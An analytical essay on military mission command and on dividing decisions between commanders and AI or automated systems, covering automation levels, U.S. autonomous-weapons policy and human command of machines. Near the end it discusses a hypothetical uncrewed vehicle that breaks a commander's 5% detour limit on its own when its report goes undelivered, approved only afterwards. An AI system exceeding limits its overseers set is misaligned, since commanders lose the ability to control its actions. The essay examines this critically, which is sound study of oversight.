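ADP 6-0 defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The July 2019 edition appears to be still current, since U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from March, lists it. The manual's seven principles matter most when an order no longer makes sense. Suppose the battalion has been ordered to hold its bridge, but arrives at five in the morning to find that a flood has brought down the middle span and jamming has cut off contact with the brigade.

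| Principle | Meaning | At the broken bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Leaders and units have the skill to do their tasks | The engineers can tell whether a ford downstream will take loaded lorries |
| Mutual trust | Commanders and subordinates rely on each other's ability and support | The battalion commander expects the brigade to back a sensible change of plan |
| Shared understanding | Everyone has a common view of the situation and the purpose | The battalion knows which road the convoy is on and roughly when it is due |
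| Commander's intent | A short statement of the purpose and desired end state | The battalion knows that the bridge mattered only as a way across for the convoy |
| Mission orders | Orders that give the result wanted and leave the method open | Nothing in the order forbids using another crossing |
| Disciplined initiative | The duty to act within the intent when the order no longer fits | The battalion moves to the ford and keeps trying to tell the brigade |
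| Risk acceptance | Taking risks that someone has weighed, while avoiding gambles | The commander leaves one platoon at the bridge, knowing that it could be attacked |

The principles depend on each other. A battalion that knows the intent but has no engineers may send the convoy into deep water. A skilled battalion that expects punishment for leaving the bridge may keep guarding it after it has been destroyed. The U.S. Army wrote these principles for human subordinates, and whether a machine could satisfy them is a separate question.

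The American manual makes disciplined initiative a duty for officers. Before acting, a subordinate should ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk of putting the rest of the operation out of step, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. Kameke's attack served the general aim of beating the French but did badly on the first test. If there is time, the subordinate should contact the commander first. When the subordinate is unsure whether to call or to seize a fleeting opportunity, the manual says to act, provided the action stays within the intent.

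The German regulations of 1906 and ADP 6-0 differ on who carries the blame. The German regulations required a subordinate to disobey or alter an order that no longer fit the situation, and to report having done so, but left the subordinate fully responsible for the disobedience. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains solely responsible for what they do. The German rule gave an officer more reason to hesitate, although the same regulations warned that failing to act was worse than choosing the wrong action.

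Germany's reasons for valuing independence in subordinates have also changed. Before 1945 the army valued it because it won battles. Sigg finds that today's Bundeswehr favours it mainly because it suits the idea of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform". German forces now also work within NATO doctrine, so the national differences may be smaller than the German term Auftragstaktik suggests.

### Uneven practice

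Armies have praised mission command more consistently than they have practised it. In 1870 some Prussian commanders suppressed their subordinates' initiative, while others struggled to get them to show any. General August von Goeben complained on the eve of Gravelotte that he kept telling his generals to act independently.

Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War found little independent action at the lower levels. Radios had improved and senior officers led from the front, so they could direct their subordinates closely and often had no need to let them act alone. One German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5% and adherence at 95%. The divisions Sigg studied were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, and attacking divisions may have behaved differently. But at higher levels, he found that ambitious generals took so much freedom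 that they sometimes contradicted the intent of their orders. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of mission command for modern armies to copy.

American officers have openly acknowledged their own difficulties with mission command. General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, said in 2019 that many soldiers found it "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, blamed distrust and an aversion to risk that bureaucracy encourages in peacetime. Lythgoe cites personality tests in which officers chosen for the War College scored below the general population on openness to experience, and those chosen to command brigades scored lower still. Other research links low openness with taking fewer risks. This evidence is indirect,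 and none of it measures how often American subordinates depart from their orders in combat or how well those departures turn out.

In June 2026 the U.S. Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence after 16 years and moved the work to another headquarters (U.S. Army, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, 2026). The closure was part of a wider reorganisation, so it is weak evidence of whether the Army still believes in mission command.

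### Two objections from inside the American military

Hill and Niemi (2017) object in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that officers start by assuming they should decentralise as much as possible, without being given the tools to work out where control ought to be. They don't think history supports this assumption. The Macedonian phalanx depended on men holding their formation, and would have fallen apart if groups within it had made their own decisions. Hill and Niemi also dispute that faster decisions are always better. George Custer decided quickly at the Little Bighorn, where the Sioux and Cheyenne destroyed his force, while the Roman general Fabius saved Rome from Hannibal by avoiding battle.

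Hill and Niemi base their main argument on the difference between situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, and situational understanding, which is knowing why and what to do about it. Sensors and networks can give awareness to almost anyone, including a staff officer far from the fighting, but understanding remains rare. They therefore want each decision to go to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time, an approach they call flexive command. Decisions tend to move to higher levels of command when political risk is high or technical problems are hard, and to lower levels when conditions change fast, communications are poor or many operations are under way at once.

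They give an example of each. The astronauts of Apollo 13 needed the engineers on the ground to work out how to make a replacement air filter. In Normandy in 1944, a soldier thought of fitting a tank with a steel nose-plate to break through hedgerows. His commander let him try it, and it worked so well that the army adopted it.

ADP 6-0 came out two years after their article and partly addresses its complaint about missing tools. Its definition of mission command includes the words "appropriate to the situation", and the manual lists considerations such as risk, training, trust and legal ambiguity. It says that crossing a river or landing troops from helicopters may need central control because many units have to act together, whereas a pursuit offers more room for initiative. But it does not explain how to weigh these considerations when they conflict, so the complaint is still partly valid.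 Flexive command is also difficult to apply because somebody has to judge who understands the situation best, and that will usually be a senior officer who thinks highly of headquarters' own understanding.

Lythgoe accepts mission command but opposes pushing every decision down to the lowest possible level. In the Suez war of 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and an intent. Some did well, but they failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The Israeli army tightened coordination between brigades and won decisively in 1967. Control still varied between divisions. General Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the Sinai coast, while Ariel Sharon's carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. The comparison with 1956 suggests that tighter coordination helped, but command was not the only thing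 that had changed. In 1967 Israel also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning.

Lythgoe's theoretical point, that shared understanding goes out of date, is stronger. At midnight the brigade and the battalion may have the same picture of the operation, but by five o'clock each has learned things the other has not. A good statement of intent slows this divergence but doesn't stop it. He therefore recommends a repeating cycle in which commanders coordinate the units, tell them the plan and its purpose, let them use their initiative, and then use their reports to coordinate them again.

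He illustrates it with the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. The Germans had rehearsed the crossing at length and written detailed orders for it. Once across, one division pushed ahead without orders and was left exposed, with almost no tanks. General Heinz Guderian hurried armour across the river, and it reached a crucial ridge just before the French did. The division's initiative succeeded because a higher commander could support it in time.

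Lythgoe also criticises the Army for telling commanders to strike a static balance between control and freedom. His reading of the 2016 field manual he quotes was reasonable, but ADP 6-0 says commanders must keep reassessing the level of control, which is close to what he wants.

Lythgoe is just as worried about commanders who control too much because they confuse risk with uncertainty. If a brigade has good reason to think the enemy will counterattack any unit beyond a certain ridge, where nobody could help, it is sensible to forbid the battalion to cross. But many commanders also tighten control when they have no idea what lies beyond the ridge. Lythgoe thinks this is backwards, because the battalion will be the first to see any surprise and needs the freedom to deal with it.

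### When the general can watch

General Christopher LaNeve, the US Army's vice chief of staff, writes in the foreword to the Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time to decide. That normally favours letting the person on the spot decide. But the sensors used to watch the enemy also show a headquarters what its own troops are doing, and commanders who can see a platoon may find it hard not to interfere in its decisions.

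US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, a collection of summaries of officers' research papers, contains several versions of this worry. Captain Stephanie Albanese (2025) argues that if AI gives every level of command the same live information, armies may sacrifice mission command for speed and efficiency. Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) describes senior officers who feel compelled to step in when they see a subordinate depart slightly from what they expected, which erodes trust. Captain Esther Yoon (2021) argues that the central operations centre spreads responsibility across such a large staff that individuals avoid taking risks. The summaries present these as arguments and include no measurements of how often the problems occur.

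In the broken bridge example, a drone shows the brigade commander most of the battalion walking away from the position it was told to hold. The picture may not show the missing span or the depth of the water at the ford. If a radio link is working, the brigade commander orders the battalion back. Next time, the battalion commander will ask before moving, and the brigade commander, seeing the battalion wait for instructions, will feel even more need to direct it.

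Sometimes a senior officer should step in, for example when the brigade knows that its own artillery is about to shell the ford. Sigg's German divisions also show that close direction can be a reasonable use of better radios. But every intervention takes senior officers' attention away from work that nobody below them can do. Friedman and Garard suggest that battalions and companies should concentrate on roughly the next 24 hours and a division on something like a week ahead, so a division commander who spends the morning watching one platoon is neglecting that longer-range work.

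As a safeguard, commanders can agree before the operation on what justifies intervening, such as a danger to friendly troops or a fact that the unit cannot know. They can also ask the unit what it can see before telling it what to do. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin (2025), in the same collection, wants exercises to include deliberate chaos so that commanders learn to trust one another before an operation requires it.

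### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

Other officers expect AI to strengthen subordinates. Matei and Reed (2025) make the most developed proposal, in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. They start from research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They therefore argue that large amounts of detail should flow up from the field and a small amount of carefully chosen guidance should flow back down.

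They divide the work into condensation and distillation. Condensation turns raw video, messages and sensor readings into organised data. Image-recognition software might label the roads and vehicles in drone footage, while a database records which unit each vehicle belongs to and where it was last seen. Distillation then extracts what a particular commander needs, guided by a short list of questions the commander has set in advance. In one of their examples, a battalion commander gets a single message instead of forty separate updates about collapsed bridges. The message says that the main supply route is compromised and recommends another route within four hours.

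Short messages are easier to read under fire and can get through a weak link that would not carry video. There is some evidence that such tools save time. In a simulation by students at West Point, AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. This does not show that the decisions were better or that subordinates used more initiative. Matei and Reed also suggest judging commanders' trust by how often they adopt the system's recommendations, but a commander who accepts everything without thinking would score well on that measure.

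More fundamentally, the proposal conflicts with part of the doctrine it is meant to serve. Matei and Reed call uneven information the essence of mission command, and in their design tactical teams see only what helps them act quickly within the commander's intent. ADP 6-0 says that decentralised execution requires sending information to the lowest possible level. A battalion that receives only a recommended alternative route cannot tell what to do if that route is also blocked. It needs to know why the first route failed, and the software has to let it read the underlying reports when time and bandwidth allow.

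The design also gives higher headquarters the full detailed picture, and Matei and Reed warn that this transparency can tempt senior leaders into micromanagement. The same program could help a battalion act alone or help a general run the battalion from a distance. The outcome depends on who sets the questions, who can see the answers, and who has the authority to act on them, which are command decisions that the software cannot make.

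### Deciding who should decide

A commander can make these choices one decision at a time. Suppose the bridge is intact after all and the battalion is holding it. The brigade has to decide who may order the bridge blown up if the enemy is about to capture it, and who may order a pursuit if the enemy column turns back.

A commander deciding how far to decentralise can start with who holds the information that will go out of date soonest. In a pursuit, that is the battalion, whose scouts can see which road the column takes, and their news may be useless in twenty minutes. For the demolition, the battalion knows how close the enemy is, while the brigade knows where the convoy is. The commander also needs to consider what the people on the spot cannot see, as Spicheren showed.

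The next consideration is how much harm uncoordinated action would do. A battalion that chases the column might leave the bridge unguarded or run into friendly artillery fire. The brigade can deal with both dangers in the order by requiring one company to stay behind and marking a line that the pursuit must not cross. A demolition at the wrong moment would strand the convoy on the far bank and leave those waiting for it without supplies.

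The next question is whether anyone can undo the act. The brigade can call off a pursuit, although it cannot bring back the people killed in it. If the bridge is destroyed, nobody can rebuild it that morning.

The last question is how often an answer from above would arrive in time. As an invented example of how this combines with the other questions, suppose that the battalion commander would make the right choice 70% of the time and the brigade, with its wider view, 90% of the time, but that only 60% of the brigade's answers arrive in time. The battalion then gets a good result 70% of the time if it acts at once, but only 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9) if it asks and waits. Asking is better only when at least 78% of answers arrive in time (0.7 ÷ 0.9).

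That calculation treats a wrong action as no worse than a missed chance. If a wrong action instead does as much harm as a right one does good, acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 and asking is worth 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48, so asking is better even over the bad link. With these numbers, asking is better whenever a wrong action does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good. An unreliable link is therefore a good reason to delegate a pursuit, but a much weaker reason to delegate an irreversible action.

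The battalion should decide on the pursuit, with the company at the bridge and the line on the map as its limits. The brigade should decide on the demolition while the link works. But the arithmetic left out any harm from waiting for an answer, and here the enemy could take the bridge while the battalion waits. The order therefore needs a fallback. For instance, it could allow the battalion commander to blow up the bridge if enemy troops reach it and the brigade has not answered within five minutes. A brigade commander who includes this fallback accepts in advance that the convoy might be stranded. Once the last lorry has crossed, the brigade has much less reason to keep the decision, and its commander can hand it over to the battalion, provided no one else needs the bridge.

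## Dividing decisions between people and machines

The brigade has divided two decisions, the pursuit and the demolition, between its headquarters and the battalion. It can divide work with software in much the same way, but it first has to identify the decisions. An order such as "resupply the battalion" contains very different choices, such as which company gets ammunition first, how to load each lorry, and which side of a crater to drive round. A planner can list them by going through the operation from start to finish and noting every point at which a person or machine has to choose. Each item should have its own deadline, information and consequences. If half of an item needs an answer within seconds and the other half can wait an hour, the planner can split it in two.

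### Four functions, each automated to a different degree

The best-known way to describe a machine's share in a task comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

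Suppose the brigade is looking for a ford. A drone photographs the river by itself and software estimates the depth, so gathering and analysis are almost fully automatic. An engineer officer then picks the crossing and soldiers drive through it, so selection and action are manual. With some guided missiles, a soldier finds and picks the target by eye and the missile flies itself there, so only the action is automatic.

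Engineers often describe degrees of automation with a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At the first step, the computer gives no help. At the second it lists all the options, at the third it narrows them to a few, and at the fourth it recommends one. At the fifth it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At the seventh it acts first and then always reports what it did, at the eighth it reports only when asked, and at the ninth it reports only if it decides to. At the tenth it acts without involving people at all.

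The fifth and sixth steps differ in what happens when the person is busy. If an officer misses one prompt in five, the actions proposed in those prompts never happen at the fifth step, but at the sixth they happen without anyone having considered them. The sixth step may suit a program that reorders spare parts, where delay does more harm than an unnecessary delivery, but it is a poor choice for opening fire.

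Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Later experiments support the concern about effects on people. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people doing worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. The experiments used laboratory tasks, which are very different from the work of a headquarters under fire, but they give a reason to think hard before automating selection.

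### Where fixed levels mislead

A single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. Critics point out that a good design can increase both. Anti-lock brakes, for instance, pump the brakes automatically and give the driver more control over where the lorry stops. Rating the four functions separately is less crude, but each is still placed on a single scale from manual to automatic.

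The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought they drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Sidney Dekker and David Woods had made a related objection in 2002, that a machine that takes over part of a job also creates new work, because somebody has to feed it data, watch it and work out why it did something odd. A list that assigns every decision but leaves out this work will make the staff look less busy than they are.

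The functions also overlap. A drone that can photograph only one of two valleys before dark has to select one, even though it is only gathering information. The drone's autonomy can also change during a flight, from following an operator's joystick for ten minutes to following its own route for the next twenty. A supplier who describes a whole product as "level six" therefore tells a commander very little. The four functions are more useful as a checklist for one decision at a time.

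### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) divides a decision into four components, according to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches: data about a situation, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, which includes inferring unobserved facts as well as forecasting. Judgement means working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values. Parasuraman's third function, selecting an action, combines prediction and judgement.

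Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads to resupply a battalion. Software estimates a 10% chance of ambush on the north road and 2% on the south road, which takes two hours longer. The north road adds 8 percentage points of risk, so it is the better choice only if an ambush would be less than 12.5 times as bad as a two-hour delay (1 ÷ 0.08). The software can estimate the chance of an ambush, but how bad a delay would be depends on whether the battalion is about to run out of ammunition or is waiting for mail, and on what the commander intends it to do next.

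Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the rest of their argument from economics. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Machine learning has had this effect on prediction, so good data and clear judgement are worth more. Both are often scarce in war, so they expect AI to make people more important there. In their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgement a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength. One reason to agree is that an enemy who knows a force depends on good data and clear aims has an incentive to spoil both.

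Their two conditions give four kinds of task. The examples here are illustrative.

| | People can state beforehand what matters | What matters is disputed or changes with the case |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Scheduling lorry maintenance: software can decide, and people check samples | Sharing scarce ammunition between two companies: software forecasts the need, and a commander chooses |
| Poor data | Recognising a new type of mine: everybody wants to find every one, but the software has seen few examples, so engineers decide which roads are safe | Responding to an explosion that may or may not be an attack: people decide, and treat the software's estimates with suspicion |

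The mine task is the one a staff is most tempted to automate too early. Everybody agrees on the aim, so the staff may not notice that there is little data to train the software. Tasks can also move between cells as conditions change. Peacetime maintenance records may predict breakdowns well until the lorries start carrying double loads on shelled roads. Somebody then has to notice that the forecasts have got worse and take back the decision.

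### Systems that plan and act over many steps

Much of the military AI of 2022 made one kind of prediction, such as the probability that a shape in a photograph was a tank. An agent of 2025 or 2026 receives a goal, chooses its own steps, uses other software, looks at the results and tries again. It makes many small choices about what matters, such as how long to keep searching, which of two conflicting instructions to follow, and when a result is good enough. Nichols's agents for buying computer hardware have to weigh a low price against the risk of a faulty part, and Nichols does not decide each purchase.

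In an early trial in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and let staff talk it into discounts. The shop lost money, even though the task seemed to belong in the top left cell of the table, since making money is a clear aim and the model could look up prices. Later that year, with newer models and a procedure that made the model check costs before quoting a price, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Running a shop differs from commanding a brigade, and the first model is now old, but the trial shows that a clear goal can still leave many choices about how to reach it unclear, and that people can settle some of those choices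 with written procedures.

Even if an agent has no values of its own and only applies those that people put into it, as a defender of the distinction could argue, those values come mostly from its developers and the people who wrote its training data. A commander who gives the agent only a goal leaves part of the judgement to them, without knowing how they would have decided.

Software can also learn to predict judgement. A program trained on a thousand of a transport officer's choices between roads may predict the next one very well, and the officer could reasonably let it decide the ordinary cases. It will have far less data on rare choices, such as whether to leave wounded soldiers behind. Goldfarb and Lindsay's condition about data still applies, but here the scarce data are about people's decisions.

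So commanders can no longer divide decisions by what machines and people are each able to do. The economic argument is weaker too, because human judgement gains value only while machines cannot supply a cheap substitute, and for routine choices they increasingly can. The distinction is still useful for identifying who set the priorities. For any decision given to an agent, a commander can ask which trade-offs it will meet and whose priorities it will use to settle them. If nobody knows, the commander has delegated choices that the order does not mention.

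### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

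CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Many people believe that the United States requires one, meaning a person who approves each attack. The 2023 text kept the directive's approach. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before units receive them. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, because the missiles can arrive too fast or in too great a number for a person to handle one by one.

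Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the older directive's ambiguities, including the phrase about human judgement. The criticism is fair, since nobody can say exactly when a level of judgement stops being appropriate. But a fixed level would be hard to write, because requiring a person to approve every shot might be sensible for a strike on a building and fatal for a ship facing thirty missiles. The directive's more specific requirements, such as the limits on time and area, are easier to check than the phrase about judgement.

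It covers weapons but excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber operations. Software that finds targets, ranks them and matches them to aircraft may therefore fall outside it, as long as the software is not part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Software with great influence over who gets killed would then come under the same sort of scrutiny as a missile. Deciding where the chain begins would be difficult, because a weather forecast also affects which targets a staff chooses.

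The directive's text may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the week of the deadline, still described the update as pending. Anyone who has to comply with the directive should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 one.

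Allies describe the human role differently. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from discussing "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", Hepworth and colleagues report. They prefer "meaningful human command" because they think "control" suits machines that people steer closely. Since the UN phrase includes both judgement and control, it seems to require some means of steering or stopping a weapon as well as a considered decision to use it. But the phrase comes from a negotiation and does not bind any state by itself. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or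 banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* of March 2026.

AI suppliers have also tried to set limits. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. In June, the White House ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system their missions depend on.

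### Responsibility for delegated acts

Commanders stay accountable for what they delegate, and under American rules this includes what they delegate to software. The Department of Defense directive holds personnel responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, and requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which excludes software.

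Several people can therefore have duties connected with one act, and one person's responsibility does not by itself reduce another's. If an engineer trained the software badly and an operator missed a warning, both may be at fault, and the commander still has to answer for the whole operation.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what a truly autonomous weapon chose to do. In his view, nobody deserves the blame, because the programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander could not control what it chose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. His argument is strong against blaming a commander for a particular choice that nobody could foresee, but weaker against holding the commander to account for using the weapon at all. An officer who orders an artillery bombardment near a village knows that shells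 sometimes land in the wrong place and has to justify the risk. Criminal guilt normally requires something more, such as knowledge or recklessness. A commander who tested a system, limited it sensibly and watched it may therefore have to answer for a terrible mistake without having committed a crime.

Junior operators can be unfairly blamed for what a machine does because they are nearest to it, even if they had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When a headquarters writes down who decides what, it should put someone's name beside a decision only if that person will have the information,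 time and authority to say no. Otherwise, it should name the officer who chose to automate the decision.

### A resupply operation in eight decisions

Suppose the battalion has held its bridge for two days. Its three companies have asked for eight lorry-loads of ammunition, water and medical supplies. The brigade has six unarmed, uncrewed, self-driving lorries and one armed drone to escort them.

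| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much does each company need? | Software estimates it, and the battalion's supply officer corrects it | Past use is a good guide, but a company under fire may not have reported its losses |
| Which company goes short? | The brigade commander | The choice puts some soldiers at more risk than others and depends on the commander's plans |
| What goes on which lorry? | Software | Weights, volumes and safety rules are known, and people can fix a mistake before departure |
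| Which road should the lorries take? | Software proposes roads with times and risks, and the transport officer picks one | The software can compare many roads, but the cost of delay changes with the battle |
| When should they leave? | The brigade's operations officer | The lorries must not meet other units on the road or friendly artillery fire |
| How should a lorry steer round a crater? | Software | The answer has to come in a fraction of a second, and a bad one usually costs only a lorry |
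| What if the road is blocked? | Software within an approved corridor, and the transport officer outside it | Staff have checked the corridor for minefields and weak bridges, but not the land beyond |
| Should the drone fire at people near the lorries? | The drone's operator, under rules the commander has set | Nobody can undo it, and the people may be refugees |

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the unarmed lorries, so they do not need its tests and reviews. It does cover the drone, but if the drone can fire only at targets its operator has picked, it counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the special senior approval. The brigade would need to check the rules again if somebody proposed mounting a gun on a lorry.

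Some of these assignments need more care than the table suggests, because the loading program could make the commander's choice without anyone noticing. If it is told to deliver as many tonnes an hour as possible, it will fill the lorries for the two companies nearest the depot and leave the third, across the river, until last, even though nobody decided that the third company should go short. To prevent this, the commander has to choose first and enter the decision as a fixed requirement, for example that every company gets at least one load of ammunition in the first trip.

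Steering a lorry is simple only while the road is empty. If the lorry meets a crowd of refugees, steering involves a decision about people's safety, so the planner should split it into two items. The software steers round objects and stops for people, and the transport officer then decides whether to wait, turn back or send someone to talk to them.

The blocked road shows why the four functions still help. The lorry's cameras detect a fallen tree, and software works out which tracks lead round it. Because one of those tracks leaves the corridor, the transport officer makes the selection, and needs to see the map and the reason for the request. The lorry then drives the track the officer picks. If the officer receives only a button marked "approve", the software has in effect made the selection too.

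The planner also has to check that the transport officer has time to answer the questions. If each of the six lorries sends one every ten minutes, the officer gets 36 an hour. Answering them at two minutes each takes 72 minutes, so the officer falls further behind every hour. The brigade could check more ground and widen the corridor. If that halved the questions, answering them would take 36 minutes an hour and leave the officer some time for other work. If nobody can check more ground, the brigade needs a second officer or fewer lorries on the road at once.

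## Giving a machine intent, tasks and limits

Once the brigade has decided which choices software may make, it has to tell the software what to do. A human subordinate can ask about an unclear order, or fill the gaps from years of training alongside the people who wrote it, but a machine may fill them in ways the commander would not have wanted.

### Mission-command principles and machines

In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, the security scholar Robert Bunker asked which principles of mission command an armed robot could satisfy. He wrote that machines do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues reconsidered six of his verdicts and raised four of them.

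| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | Software can hold a working model of the mission and its limits without understanding them as a person does |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the software goals and bounds for its planning |
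| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Software can work out a method from a stated result |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | Software can solve a problem that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Software can estimate risks and compare options |

The evidence for the four higher verdicts is thin. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI, but they argue mainly from a fictional story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The story illustrates what initiative by a machine might look like, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle would behave so well. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of the mission.

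Risk acceptance probably deserves a lower mark than either paper gives it. Software can estimate a risk, but accepting it takes judgement. In the story, the commander exercises that judgement by choosing among three routes the vehicle offers.

The two papers agree on trust, and the interviews with 17 serving Australian officers in *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) help to explain why. Officers trust one another partly because of honesty, respect and a sense of mutual obligation. A machine offers none of these, so people judge it on whether it is reliable, predictable and useful, and they forgive its errors less readily than a colleague's. On one British exercise, a new digital map showed some friendly units in out-of-date positions. The staff began checking every location by radio and eventually went back to paper.

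Soldiers can also trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour the radio beacon it has followed most often. The platoon might trust it as they would a loyal dog.

### Meaningful human command and meaningful human control

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. They argue that constant oversight needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine to the speed of the person watching. Under meaningful human command, a commander instead gives the machine an intent and limits, and the machine acts on its own within those limits. People test and certify its behaviour beforehand, and the military unit as a whole is accountable for the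 result.

In their story, the commander chooses a partly hidden track for the vehicle and orders it to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if it becomes easier to detect than expected, and must send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dry ground throws up dust, so the vehicle slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time, and tells the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives.

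A defender of control can reasonably answer much of this by saying that certified bounds and reporting rules are a form of control, which people exercise in advance. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that control does not have to mean steering by remote. They list four elements that definitions of control share: trained and well-informed operators, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and well-tested system, and clear accountability.

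The two sides' real disagreement is over what a machine may do when nobody can intervene. The vehicle went past a limit when nobody could stop it, and the commander approved this only when it was too late to decide otherwise. That is easy to forgive when the casualty is stable and the detour is short, but it would be much harder to forgive if an armed drone applied the same reasoning to a limit on where it could fire.

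The commander's order was also incomplete, because it did not specify whether the vehicle should go ahead if nobody answered. A better order would separate preferences, such as a target time, from fixed limits. The machine would be allowed to trade preferences against each other to serve the intent, but not to break a limit, however it interpreted the intent. Much of the dispute between command and control would then be about which limits should be fixed.

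### Calling a play

Engineers worked on ways to delegate to machines long before language models could follow a spoken order. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five ways for a supervisor to delegate: give the machine a goal, give it a full or partial plan, list things it must avoid, list things it must include, or set priorities for it to apply by itself. The machine must either comply with instructions of the first four kinds or report that it cannot, but it must follow priorities as well as it can.

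Miller's Playbook system borrows its main idea from sport, where a coach calls a play by name and the players already know its purpose and rough shape. In a prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator might call "Airfield Denial". This play already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and may include suppressing air defences. The operator enters a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous, and can then leave the rest of the planning to the software or open up any stage and set details such as the formation or the aircraft to use. If the target is too far for the fuel available, the software reports that the plan will not work. A complete plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

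Delegating a task to a machine works only if the person and the machine break the task down in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, call this shared breakdown a hierarchical task model, which divides a mission into tasks and smaller subtasks. An operator who tells a drone to "search the road" then knows what it will do at each step, and can change one step without rewriting the others.

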